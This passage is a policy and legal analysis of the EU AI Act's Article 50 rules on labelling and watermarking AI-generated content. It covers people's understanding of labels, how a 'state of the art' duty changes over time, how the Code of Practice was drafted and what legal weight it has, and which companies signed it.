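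Research on the EU's organic food logo, a leaf made of stars, supports the case for adding words to a symbol. Among about 500 Germans, almost 90 per cent clearly identified the logo as an organic mark when it included "BIO" or "ECO", compared with under 70 per cent for the original (University of Bonn, 2025). Familiarity also grows slowly. *Enhancing Sustainability Label Effectiveness Through Logo Design Modification* (Hartmann, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 56 per cent of the EU population recognised the logo, although it has been compulsory on packaged organic food since 2010.

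### People notice the label and draw the wrong conclusion

The best recent evidence on how labels affect belief comes from *"That's another doom I haven't thought about"* (2026), a study by CISPA (a German information security research centre), Ruhr University Bochum and a Max Planck institute. The researchers first held five focus groups, whose members mostly expected labels to help. They then surveyed 1,342 people in the United States and Europe, who judged true and false claims shown with real or AI-generated images.

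Labels made people more sceptical of false claims with AI-generated images, but also less willing to believe true claims when the image carried a label. False claims with real photographs became more credible when other images were labelled, presumably because people took a missing label as a sign of authenticity. The Horst Görtz Institute's *AI Labels in Practice*, the Bochum researchers' own account, notes that participants found the labels less helpful once they had to use them.

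These participants noticed the labels and probably knew what the letters meant, but they read "AI-generated" as "untrue". The Code's drafters write that disclosure should inform people about artificial origin and not about trustworthiness, so by the drafters' standard the participants misunderstood the labels. A test that only checked whether people noticed a label would not detect this.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, similarly found in its literature review that AI labels lower the credibility of news whatever its quality. It also warned the Code's drafters that people may take unlabelled content for human work. That mistake is easy to make because, as *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains, Article 50 requires a visible label only for deep fakes and qualifying text. A wholly AI-generated cartoon may therefore carry no label, while a real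 photograph with one altered face needs one.

Labelling more content would reduce this problem, but Tech Policy Press' *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* argues that people learn to ignore labels they see everywhere. The EBU (2026) and several private broadcasters told the Commission in June that its draft definition of a deep fake would lead to "systematic over-labelling" of trusted media.

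### When is it "obvious" that a machine is answering?

Article 50(1) exempts a provider from telling people that they are interacting with an AI if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find this obvious in the situation where they meet the system. The European Commission bases this person on the "average consumer" that courts use in EU consumer law, and has the provider define them in two steps. The provider first works out who is likely to interact with the system, including people it did not have in mind, and then how informed and attentive an average member of that audience is. It then judges whether that person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The exemption applies only if there is "almost no doubt left".

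The Commission lists several cases on each side of the line. The table applies the two steps to one from each:

| | Internal assistant for employees | Realistic robot pet |
|---|---|---|
| Intended audience | Trained staff with a company login | The buyer and the household |
| Others likely to meet it | Nobody, if the login works | Visitors, small children, people with dementia |
| The average member | Knows that the company uses AI for such questions | May know little about AI and expects an animal to be an animal |
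| Design | A chat window for HR or IT questions | Imitates the look and behaviour of a live pet |
| Obvious? | Yes, no notice needed | No, notice needed |

The employee assistant's exemption depends on who uses it and how it is presented. If the company opens the same software to customers as a helpdesk, the exemption no longer applies, because the Commission lists helpdesk chatbots as a case that needs a notice. Adding untrained temporary staff would change the average member of the audience, which could also end the exemption. A human name and portrait might do the same, since the Commission counts a human profile picture as a factor that makes it less obvious that users are dealing with a machine.

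A sentence in the robot pet's manual wouldn't be enough, because the duty applies to each person's first interaction and a visiting grandchild may not have read the manual. The robot can't easily detect who is new, so a visible tag on its collar is probably more practical than a spoken announcement.

Much of this test is easier to check than the word "obvious" suggests. The Commission says providers can't rely on the exemption where the public may include vulnerable people for whom the interaction is less obvious. For most products on open sale, an inspector can therefore settle the question by checking who has access. The main exceptions are cases obvious to everyone, such as an AI function that only operates a home appliance, or computer-controlled characters in a game that clearly has one player.

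### Could there be a pass mark for understanding?

EU medicines law requires package leaflets to be legible, clear and easy to use, and this requirement is already tested on people. The Commission's 2009 readability guideline describes a test with two rounds of ten people. A leaflet passes if 90 per cent of participants can find a piece of information and 90 per cent of those can show that they understand it (81 per cent of all participants).

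A similar rule for AI labels could require that at least 80 per cent of a panel who see a post on a phone for three seconds answer that AI made or altered the picture. A second threshold could limit the share who conclude that the depicted event is false. An independent laboratory would run the test. These figures are invented, but the rule would have all five parts of a testable specification.

The panel would need to be larger than those used for leaflets. If 16 of 20 people understand a label, the true share in the population could plausibly be between 56 and 94 per cent. With 400 of 500, the range narrows to about 76 to 84 per cent. An average can also hide poor understanding among the people the law is most meant to protect. If 90 per cent of 400 younger participants understand the label but only 40 per cent of 100 older ones do, the whole panel still reaches 80 per cent. A threshold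 would therefore have to apply to each group separately, and probably to each language.

Lawyers have a more basic objection to a fixed percentage, at least for "obvious". EU legislators wrote in the recitals of the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices that the average consumer test is not a statistical test, and that courts must use their own judgement. In *Gut Springenheide*, a 1998 case about egg packaging, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a survey when they had particular difficulty deciding whether a claim was misleading, and left each court to determine what percentage of misled consumers was significant. A survey result can therefore inform an authority's decision on a chatbot, but a fixed percentage would conflict with the law that the Commission says it is following.

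A label's score also depends on when it is tested. A new icon will score badly at first because nobody has learned it, and on an 80 per cent threshold the organic logo would have failed more than a decade after it became compulsory. Later, a label that once passed may score lower as people get used to it. And a local newspaper can't run a 500-person panel for each label it designs.

These objections apply mainly to testing every deployer, and less to elements that many companies share, such as the EU icons or a standard wording for "no mark found". The Commission could test those once, publish the scores, repeat the test every few years, and leave inspectors to check only whether deployers place the label correctly. It has already done part of this for the label on commercial guarantees of durability. London Economics' *Design and behavioural research study to create an EU harmonised label*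 (2025) describes a behavioural experiment on how well people understood and recognised the designs, and the Commission published the final report.

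## "Technically feasible" and "state of the art": a standard that moves

Article 50(2) requires its four qualities only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Both technical feasibility and accepted good practice change over time, so a watermark that complies in 2026 may fall short in 2028 without being altered. A compliance test therefore needs to specify a date as well as a threshold.

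### What the two terms mean

In its Guidelines, the European Commission treats a solution as technically feasible if providers can implement it with currently available technology, methods and engineering practices. Providers don't have to use solutions that are still in development or not yet on the market. Feasibility is also objective, so it doesn't depend on an individual provider's resources and skills. If other companies sell a working tool, a start-up with three employees can't call video watermarking infeasible because none of them knows how to do it. The start-up can use a watermark from its model supplier or a specialist, but it remains responsible for the result.

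Feasibility can still depend on the system's design, because the Commission judges it within the system's own architecture and operating environment. A watermark that is easy to add on a provider's servers may be impractical in a model that runs on users' phones. Providers choose their architecture, though, and the Commission doesn't address whether they may rely on a difficulty created by that choice.

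The European Commission defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, and accepted by practitioners as good practice. It doesn't have to include the latest research if that is still experimental. This definition comes from *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which concerns a different part of the AI Act. In it, the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec for standards in ten areas of high-risk AI, including risk management and cybersecurity but not the marking of outputs.

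The core of the wording is even older. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use almost the same sentence in their general vocabulary of standardisation. ISO's risk-management standard for medical devices adds a note that the state of the art need not be the most advanced solution.

Advice on controlling false positives in watermark detection is not yet "consolidated." *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (November 2026) found that existing watermarks often exceed their advertised false positive rate. In conformal calibration, a provider sets the detector's cutoff from a sample of texts. The paper advises against this method where false accusations would do serious harm and the texts people check may change unpredictably. A month earlier, Delbianco and colleagues had proposed it for Article 50 audits. While researchers still give conflicting advice on how to set a cutoff, an authority could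 hardly fault a provider for following either paper.

### Three levels of technical progress in German law

Lawmakers have tied rules to technical progress for much longer than AI has existed, and German law has the best-known analysis of how they do it. In 1972, German authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The appeal court doubted that the Atomic Energy Act set concrete enough criteria for such a reactor and referred the question upwards. This led to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), which compares three formulas:

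- Generally accepted rules of technology: authorities only have to find out what most practitioners think. This is easy to establish but lags behind new developments.
- State of the art: a technique can count before it has general recognition and practical confirmation. The law keeps up better, but authorities and courts find it harder to establish the facts.
- State of science and technology: the law refers to existing scientific knowledge and so has to keep up with the newest findings. The Atomic Energy Act uses this formula.

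The court upheld the Act's open wording. It reasoned that rigid safety rules would hold back technical development and leave people less protected, so the law has to tolerate some uncertainty. It also acknowledged a drawback: authorities and courts must supply the detail that the legislature left out. Engineers working with Article 50(2) now have to do the same.

German legislation has since used many variants of these clauses. DVGW, the German technical association for gas and water, cites a count of about forty. EU law has its own variants, and the table lists the most relevant ones beside the German formulas.

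| Formula | Where it applies | What a technique needs in order to count |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Many German technical rules | Proven in practice and accepted by most practitioners |
| State of the art (German sense) | German rules on hazardous substances and industrial safety | Advanced, preferably proven in the field |
| State of science and technology | German Atomic Energy Act | Support in current scientific knowledge |
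| State of the art, weighed with cost and risk | Security clause of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Available on the market, according to data protection authorities |
| Generally acknowledged state of the art | Article 50(2); EU medical device regulation | Consolidated and accepted as good practice |

The words "generally acknowledged" place Article 50(2) lower on the German scale than "state of the art" alone would suggest. The Commission requires that a technique be accepted as good practice, which the German court associated with the lowest level. A provider can therefore wait longer before adopting a new technique, and an authority can more easily establish which techniques qualify by looking at what competent providers already do.

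However, a survey of common practice may not show that the Code has become outdated. The Commission describes the Code as aligned with the state of the art, and about 190 companies have signed it. If most large providers follow the Code, common practice will look like the Code.

Article 50(2) also differs from the Atomic Energy Act when the necessary technology doesn't exist. According to the full German text of the *Kalkar* judgment, authorities must refuse a licence if nobody can yet build a precaution that scientists consider necessary. Under Article 50(2), a provider that can't yet build a robust watermark may still sell its system and must do only what is feasible.

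artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* notes that the Commission may request further standards for other parts of the Act. A future standard would help providers, but even if it matched the state of the art when published, it could fall behind later. *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, points out that German courts allow for the possibility that standards lag behind good practice.

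### What cost can excuse

The European Commission lets providers consider the cost of a solution when it is out of proportion to a marginal gain for people trying to recognise AI content. The Guidelines connect this with the narrow exceptions for closed products such as car navigation and for strictly technical output inside companies. They give no rule for weighing cost against gains in detection.

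An older EU test is more specific. As KAN explains, the Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive treats a safety solution as state of the art if it uses the most effective technical means, is generally available on the market, and has a reasonable cost. Whether the cost is reasonable depends on the total cost of that category of machine and the seriousness of the harm, not on the manufacturer's finances. A similar approach would suit Article 50(2), where a company's finances are also irrelevant to feasibility. An authority would then compare the cost of a watermark with the cost of generating the image.

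If a new watermark added 2 per cent to the cost of each picture and cut a removal tool's success rate from 90 to 20 per cent, a provider could hardly refuse it on grounds of cost. If it doubled the cost and cut the success rate only to 85 per cent, the provider would have a good argument for refusing. These figures are invented, and no rule covers the wide range of cases between them. For text, running costs will rarely be an excuse, because SynthID-Text slows a model down so little. Replacing detectors and repeating tests may cost more.

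### A watermark breaks on a Tuesday

Suppose an image generator puts signed metadata and a widely used watermark into every picture. Researchers then publish a free tool that removes the watermark in seconds without visible damage. The next day, the generator still marks every picture, and the detector still finds the watermark in any picture that hasn't been through the tool, so reliability is unchanged but robustness has fallen. The signed metadata remains as a second layer, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A chatbot's free-form text would have no second layer. Is the image generator's provider now in breach?

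On one reading, the duty shrinks with what is feasible:

1. Article 50(2) requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible.
2. A solution is feasible only if it is already developed and available.
3. On Wednesday, no available watermark withstands the tool.
4. The provider therefore doesn't owe a watermark that withstands it, and isn't in breach for keeping the old one.

This argument is sensible, because a fine can't make a company do the impossible. But the provider would have to support the third premise, which is a factual claim. The tool may exploit a flaw in one watermark while a rival product resists it. The proof that strong watermarks are impossible doesn't establish the premise either, because it doesn't rule out a watermark that withstands this particular tool.

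The reading also means that if all companies use the same watermark, one tool lowers the requirement for all of them, and none has a legal reason to look for something better.

The duty also can't disappear entirely. The phrase "as far as this is technically feasible" qualifies the sentence about the quality of the solutions. The sentence before it requires providers to mark outputs and make them detectable, without that qualifier, so a provider can't respond to the tool by switching the watermark off. The Commission's narrow exemption for live game scenes makes this distinction slightly less clear.

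On the opposite reading, the provider must move to something better:

1. Providers must continuously adapt their solutions, in a "timely and proportionate manner", as technology and the state of the art evolve.
2. The duty covers every output for as long as the system is on the market, so tests from before the launch aren't enough.
3. Practitioners don't accept a watermark that anyone can remove with a free tool as good practice.
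4. The provider must therefore replace it.

The second premise is sound. Under EU product law, a product usually has to meet the requirements in force when it went on the market, but Article 50(2) refers to outputs, and the system produces new ones every day. The first premise comes from non-binding Guidelines, but a court could reach the same conclusion from the words "shall ensure".

The third premise is premature. The state of the art rests on consolidated findings, and on Wednesday nobody has reproduced the researchers' result. Under this definition, providers don't have to adopt every new technique, and for the same reason an old technique doesn't become unacceptable overnight. The conclusion also depends on there being a better technique, and there may not be one for months.

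The better view combines the two readings. On any given day, a provider owes the best marking available at a proportionate cost, and it has to keep checking whether better marking has become available at such a cost. The tool alone therefore doesn't put the provider in breach on Wednesday.

The Court of Justice reached a comparable result under the GDPR in 2023, in a case about hackers who had published data from the Bulgarian tax agency. It held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security measures were inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove they were appropriate. If authorities follow this approach, a provider with no record of its tests will struggle to prove that its measures were appropriate.

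The provider's position then worsens as the facts develop. The intervals below are only illustrative.

| Time since Tuesday | What has happened | Provider's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | The tool is public and nobody has confirmed the result | No breach, but the provider should test the tool on its own pictures |
| 3 weeks | Two other laboratories confirm the result | A signatory of the Code must take corrective action |
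| 4 months | A rival watermark withstands the tool at a similar cost | Infeasibility is no longer an argument, so the provider needs a plan for switching |
| 1 year | Most large providers have switched | Keeping the old watermark is probably a breach |

If someone published a watermark's secret key, the provider could start marking with a new key within days, so it couldn't claim that a remedy was infeasible. It would still have to test the new key. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* measured false positive rates key by key and counted a key as bad if its rate was more than 1.5 times the advertised one. The paper recommends that providers control the rate for the key they deploy, because a good average over many keys is a poor guide to the rate for any single key.

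Some image watermarks hide their message without a secret key. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) reports the criticism that these watermarks are highly vulnerable under Kerckhoffs' principle, a basic rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Once such a method is public, the provider has no key to change and has to replace the method.

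### How the rules keep up

The European Commission expects providers to adapt continuously, and its final text of the Code turns this into a testing duty. Signatories must test their solutions before launch and "regularly thereafter", in conditions that represent real use. They must also correct any substantiated shortcoming that they find or others report. Neither duty has a time limit. A company that tests every January could go 11 months without learning about a February attack, unless someone reports it.

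Delbianco and colleagues propose a tighter certificate for text watermarks. It would cover one combination of model version, detector version and key period, and the provider would recalibrate the detector after launch. An inspector could then check whether the certificate matches the system in use.

The rules change more slowly than the technology. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review could come as late as June 2028. The European Commission allows for earlier updates in response to technical developments. The Commission will review its Guidelines "as soon as necessary" and may amend or withdraw them. Fortunately, the Code names hardly any specific watermark, so its text doesn't need to change when one is broken.

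Signatories to the European Commission's Code can replace the two layers without waiting for a review if they can prove that the alternative is as good. Until recognised evaluation methods exist, they can prove this with documented internal tests, which the authorities can check.

To prove that one technique is as good as another, a tester needs a margin for how much worse it may perform, which the Code doesn't set. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test whether a cheaper drug works as well as an established one. Suppose detectors find the current marks in 95 per cent of edited pictures, and the new technique is in fact just as good. If the margin is five percentage points, the tester needs about 240 pictures per technique for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the new one is within it, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. If the margin is one point, the tester needs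 about 5,900.

A new watermark might also survive cropping better than the old one but work with fewer companies' detectors. The Code asks signatories to balance the four qualities as well as possible, but an alternative technique has to reach the required level on each of them. On a strict reading, a large gain in robustness can't make up for inadequate interoperability.

### Content already in circulation

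The European Commission doesn't require anyone to mark outputs from before 2 August 2026. It only encourages those who spread older unlabelled deep fakes to label them if they can do so without disproportionate effort. But the deployer's labelling duty applies to a text on a matter of public interest that a company generated in July 2026 and published in September.

Neither the Guidelines nor the Code requires a provider to re-mark pictures whose watermark has since been broken. The provider couldn't do so anyway, because the copies are on other people's phones and websites. It still controls the detector, so the Code's rules on old marks focus on the detector. A replacement detector must read the old marks and detect at least as well as the one it replaces.

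The Code sets no end date for this duty. To fulfil it, a company has to preserve more than the detection software. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) concludes that companies have to store and version the other things detection can depend on, such as tokenizers, secret keys and model parameters, to keep old content verifiable.

Every old key also adds a chance of error, just as every additional company's detector does. A provider that changes its key once a month has 120 keys after ten years. If its detector tries all of them, each with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it wrongly flags about 70 per cent of unmarked texts. With yearly changes, it would have ten keys to try. Stricter cutoffs can bring the overall rate back to 1 per cent, but they increase the length of text needed for reliable detection. For the best-case one-round watermark described earlier, the minimum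 rises from 147 tokens to about 182 with ten keys and 217 with 120 keys. The 217-token minimum is above the Code's 200-token limit.

After a key leak, the duty to read old marks can cause harm. Anyone with the leaked key can put the old mark on new content, and a detector that still accepts the key will attribute that content to the provider. Rejecting the key would prevent this, but the detector would also stop recognizing the mark on genuine content. The Code contains no exception for compromised keys. A sensible detector would report the old mark separately, with a warning that others have had the key since a certain date.

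Signed metadata handles a leaked key better because a trusted time-stamp shows that a signature existed before the leak. A watermark normally carries no trusted date, so a genuine mark made before the leak can't be told apart from a forgery made after it. *PP-Mark* (2026), which presents an image watermark with a publicly checkable proof, has a similar weakness if its key leaks. It suggests using the image's Content Credentials to record the key's period of use, the provider's schedule for changing keys and an address for checking withdrawn keys. This works only while the metadata stays attached.

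### What marking would need to copy cryptography

Cryptographers deal with ageing techniques by publishing lists with dates. SHA-1, a hash function from 1995, is an example. Its security depends on nobody finding a collision, meaning two different files with the same hash, because a forger could then move a signature from one file to the other. Finding one by trial and error takes about 2⁸⁰ steps. In 2005, researchers described a method that needed about 2⁶⁹, some 2,000 times fewer.

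In 2006, before anyone had produced a SHA-1 collision, the US standards institute NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2010, a deadline it later extended to the end of 2013. Researchers in Amsterdam and at Google published the first collision in 2017, and in 2022 NIST told agencies to end the remaining uses by the end of 2030. A separate NIST rule let agencies keep checking old signatures.

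Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) revises its cryptographic recommendations every year. For encrypted internet connections, it lists the year up to which it recommends each method, with a plus sign if it may extend the period. Companies and authorities can check whether a method is on the list and how long it is recommended, although the recommendations aren't generally binding.

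Signed metadata can use this system almost unchanged, because it relies on ordinary hash functions and signatures. The C2PA specification already distinguishes algorithms that software may use for new records from deprecated ones that it may only check. For watermarks, several things are missing:

- A common measure of strength: everyone could compare 2⁶⁹ steps with 2⁸⁰. Watermark tests have no such common unit, and Nemecek and colleagues point out that Article 50 doesn't require evaluation under a shared protocol.
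- Open methods: anyone could attack SHA-1 because its design was public. Anthropic doesn't disclose the settings of its text watermark, so outsiders can't properly measure how close it is to failing.
- A successor: NIST had published the SHA-2 family before the 2005 attack. No available text watermark reliably survives translation, so there is nothing to switch to.
- Dates in the mark: a rule that treats new and old marks differently works only if a detector can tell them apart.
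- A publisher: no public body maintains a list of acceptable watermarks with end dates. The European Commission's Code mentions a possible EU repository of recognised standards and technologies, which could become one.

Expiry dates also work better for methods that weaken gradually than for those that fail without warning. The 2005 attack left agencies several years to change, but in 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for encryption that would resist quantum computers, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Watermarks may well fail suddenly too, because a new image generator that repaints pictures can remove them even if nobody designed it to.

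An official list could make such a failure worse by steering most providers towards the same few watermarks. The list would therefore need an emergency procedure for removing a broken technique within days, and a separate deadline for providers to replace it.

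## Who decides that a measure is adequate

There is no public list of approved watermarks, so a provider that wants to know whether its marking is good enough depends on several bodies. Six experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission and the AI Board then declared it adequate. Only market surveillance authorities or the AI Office can decide whether a particular company's watermark complies, and courts can overturn their decisions.

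### The people who wrote the Code

On 4 September 2025, the AI Office invited organisations to take part in the drafting, which began on 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026). The Office appointed six academics to lead the work. Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess wrote the section for providers, and Anja Bechmann, Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan wrote the section for deployers.

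The European Commission admitted generative AI companies, developers of marking techniques, associations of deployers, civil society groups and academics as participants. It also invited observers who had relevant expertise but didn't meet the entry criteria. The Commission puts the number of participants at "over 187". But Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives the same figure for written submissions to the public consultation and mentions "hundreds of participants", so the Commission may have confused the two.

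Participants commented in workshops and in writing. Where they disagreed, the six experts tried to balance the views and settled the wording themselves. A group of members of the European Parliament also commented on the first draft. Member states did so through the AI Board, so the Board helped shape the text it later assessed.

### What changed between December and June

The experts published drafts in December 2025 and March 2026 and the final text in June. The table follows four of the provisions for providers.

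| Subject | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required techniques | Signed metadata and a watermark, plus fingerprinting or logging where those two fall short | Signed metadata and a watermark | The same, with fingerprinting and logging optional |
| Publicly readable signpost to the right detector | One alternative to a shared detector | Required watermark in audio, images and video | One of four routes to interoperability |
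| Short text | No exemption, but a question to participants about thresholds | No watermark where it would be unreliable | No watermark below 200 tokens |
| Proof that one technique can replace two layers | Equal or better results | Independently verified benchmarks | Documented internal tests until recognised methods exist |

Other duties also became lighter. The December draft required signatories that supplied models to other companies to provide forensic detection, which is optional in the final Code. It also required a signed certificate of origin for text that can't carry metadata, but by March the experts only encouraged this. For deployers, they dropped a taxonomy that separated fully AI-generated content from AI-assisted content.

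Two of the four quality requirements were easier to measure in the December draft than in the final Code. For reliability, Bontcheva and colleagues asked for low false positive and false negative rates on samples that the developers had not used. The final Code mentions only "error rate", which it defines to cover only one of the two. For effectiveness, the December draft required marking that is cheap, fast and harmless to the quality of the output, which is close to what Souverain had proposed a month earlier. An engineer can measure all three. In the final Code, effectiveness instead depends on whether people understand the detector's result, which fits the law's purpose better but is harder to test.

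The last row of the table shows the change that most affects who decides. Under the March draft, a signatory that wanted to use a single technique needed independently verified benchmarks. The final Code drops that condition for now, so the signatory supplies both the technique and the evidence for it. The drafters had a practical reason, since Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that common benchmarks have yet to emerge.

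Some changes loosened the Code, but the required public watermark was new in March, and Garina finds the final text considerably more detailed and operational than the first draft.

### Who pressed for the changes

In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) give one general reason for the lighter duties, which is that they made the elements that went beyond the AI Act voluntary. They had little choice once they accepted that an element went beyond the Act, because a code that helps companies comply with the Act can hardly demand more than the Act does.

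The drafts don't attribute any change to a particular company, government or campaign group. In March the experts conceded that the public watermark "cannot provide security guarantees", but they defended it as useful when someone has removed the metadata. Three months later they made it optional. Objections from companies could explain this, and so could the technical weakness the experts had already admitted. The 200-token line also has two possible explanations, since providers gain from it and the statistics of short texts support some threshold.

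### Three legal effects that people confuse

Adherence to the Code, the finding that the Code is adequate, and a presumption of conformity all make compliance easier to show, but in different ways.

| | Adherence to the Code | Adequacy assessment | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it concerns | One company's conduct | The Code as a whole | A product that meets a harmonised standard |
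| Where it comes from | The company carries out and documents the measures | The Commission and the AI Board | The Act, once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal |
| Effect in a dispute | Evidence that an authority must weigh and may find insufficient | An authority can hardly call the Code's general approach unsuitable | An authority has to show that the product breaches the law anyway |
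| Available for Article 50(2) | Yes | Yes, since July 2026 | No |

Suppose an inspector crops 100 pictures from an image generator, and the generator's detector finds the watermark in only 60. The provider has signed the Code and can show that it applied both metadata and a watermark, tested them and kept records. This is good evidence of compliance, but the inspector can still conclude that the watermark isn't robust enough. The adequacy assessment helps the provider defend its choice to combine metadata with a watermark, because the Commission endorsed that approach in the Code. The Commission did not assess this particular watermark, so the assessment doesn't help the provider defend the 40 misses.

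If a harmonised standard carried a presumption of conformity and required detection in 55 of 100 cropped pictures, the provider would be much safer, because the inspector would have to prove that a product that met the standard still broke the law.

A company that signs the code promises to carry out its measures, but gains no presumption of conformity even if it keeps that promise. Authorities also keep the power to investigate signatories, as the law firm Reed Smith (2026) points out. The European Commission's Guidelines therefore go too far in including "legally certain" when they describe adherence as a "straightforward, predictable, and legally certain" way to demonstrate compliance. CEPIC's *Code of Practice on the Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a notice from a picture industry association, goes further and wrongly states that signing "will be presumed to demonstrate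 conformity to the law".

### Articles 40 and 41 don't reach Article 50

Article 40 of the AI Act creates the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. In the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, this presumption covers the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations for general-purpose AI models, meaning large models that can serve many purposes. Article 50 is in a different chapter and belongs to neither group. Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications when standards are missing, and the text on the European Commission's *Article 41* page limits their presumption in the same way.

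A provider of a high-risk system that also generates text is presumed to meet the high-risk requirements if it follows every harmonised standard for such a system. It still has to show separately that it marks the text properly.

The amending regulation of July 2026 could have closed the gap but did not. Its official text on EUR-Lex obliges the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", but only for high-risk systems, which its 2025 request also covered. The experts wrote in their March draft that marking standards still needed work on recording a file's history and making watermarks interoperable.

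A provider that met a future European watermarking standard would have strong evidence of good practice, but it would gain no presumption of conformity unless legislators also amended Article 40. For now, the Commission has largely left developing good practice to the companies that signed the Code. It announced two task forces, starting in September 2026, in which they will share methods and advance the state of the art. They will therefore help define the level of practice that authorities later expect of everyone.

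### The assessment of July 2026

The European Commission and the AI Board both found that the Code adequately covers the duties of providers and deployers on marking and labelling. The Commission adopted its opinion on 8 July 2026, and the Board followed on 9 July. Companies could sign from June, but their signatures counted only if both assessments were positive, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

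Two bodies gave a verdict because the old version of the Act required it. Less than three weeks later, Regulation 2026/1744 changed the procedure by amending Article 50(7), the only paragraph of Article 50 that it changed, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| | Until 26 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a code | The AI Office and the AI Board, each separately | The Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
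| Approval by implementing act | Possible, and gives the code general validity in the EU | No longer provided for |
| If the code is inadequate | The Commission may adopt common rules | The same |

For companies, a single assessment under the new procedure has the same legal effects as the two earlier ones, as the European Commission states, but member states have lost some influence. Under the old rule, the Board, which is made up of member state representatives, published its own finding. The Board now gives an opinion that the Commission has to take very seriously but doesn't have to follow. The first revision of the Code will go through the new procedure.

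Unlike the Code, common rules under Article 50(7) would bind every provider and deployer in scope, including those that refuse to sign the Code. A committee of member states would also vote on the rules first, and a large enough majority could block them. The Commission can adopt them only if it finds a code inadequate, so it cannot do so for now because it found the Code adequate in July.

### Are experts and companies the right people to write the rules?

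Marking is technical, and the people who build watermarks know best what those watermarks can withstand. A small group of experts can also work quickly. The six took about seven months from the start of drafting to the final Code, while the European standards for high-risk systems came late. Without the Code, providers would have had only the Commission's one-sentence definitions of the four adjectives to work from. The Act's legislators chose this method and left final decisions on infringements to public authorities and courts.

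Critics of such arrangements object mainly to industry influence, lack of public access and weak accountability. Two Court of Justice rulings on harmonised standards set out how EU law treats rules that private bodies write.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a European standard written by a private body. An Irish builder had put up a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock that contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the builder sued its supplier. The rock's quality was judged partly against the standard, so the Irish Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice. The Court reasoned that the standard was part of EU law because the Commission had requested it, supervised it and cited it in the Official Journal, and because the citation gave it legal effects.

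In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused because the standards bodies own the copyright and sell the texts. The Court ruled for the organisations because harmonised standards are part of EU law, which created an overriding public interest in letting people read them free of charge.

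The objection about access is weak for the Code itself, since the Commission publishes all of it free of charge. Anyone could also read both drafts and follow the changes. Harmonised standards have been less accessible, which is one reason the organisations had to go to court.

Industry influence is harder to judge. Generative AI companies can pay staff to spend months attending workshops and writing submissions, which small civil society groups often can't do. Most of the known changes after December made signatories' duties lighter, as one would expect if companies had pushed hard. But the limits of the Act and the state of the technology would have produced many of the same changes, so the evidence doesn't show that industry influence decided any provision. A record of which participants had asked for each change would help to show whether it did.

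The weakest point is accountability. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council voted on the Code. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, chose the experts and organised their work. The Commission then judged the result adequate and wrote the Guidelines that interpret the same law, and the AI Office will enforce that law against many of the largest providers. Because the Commission has publicly called the Code adequate, it may hesitate to find a signatory that follows the Code in breach, since that could suggest the Code was too lenient.

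*James Elliott* only partly solves this. The Commission initiated and supervised the Code, as it does with harmonised standards, but the Code creates no presumption of conformity and the Act gives it no binding force. Nobody knows yet whether the Court would treat it as part of EU law. A direct challenge to the adequacy opinion would probably fail because the EU treaties exclude opinions from actions for annulment. An indirect challenge may be possible. In a 2021 case brought by a French banking federation, the Court held that it could not annul the European Banking Authority's non-binding guidelines in a direct action, but could review their validity when a national court asked. By analogy, a company or consumer group in a dispute over Article 50 could ask a national court to refer the question of the opinion's validity to the Court.

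### Who has signed and who has not

On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 organisations had signed both. Only the 103 undertake to mark content and supply detectors. Not all of them sell generative systems, since suppliers of marking tools may also sign.

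Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Black Forest Labs have signed the providers' section. Meta signed although it had refused to sign the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose AI models. Deployers that signed include the airline Lufthansa, several Greek news sites, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. According to the Commission, about half of the first 190 signatories were small and new companies.

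Amazon, Apple, Elon Musk's xAI, Adobe, Midjourney and ElevenLabs were not on the list in November. TikTok was missing too, although it has a detector in preview. A company that isn't on the list may still mark its content. Adobe helped to develop Content Credentials, and ElevenLabs has adopted Google's SynthID watermark. One possible reason to stay out is that a signatory has to accept a whole section, so a company that objects to one measure can't sign up to the rest of that section.

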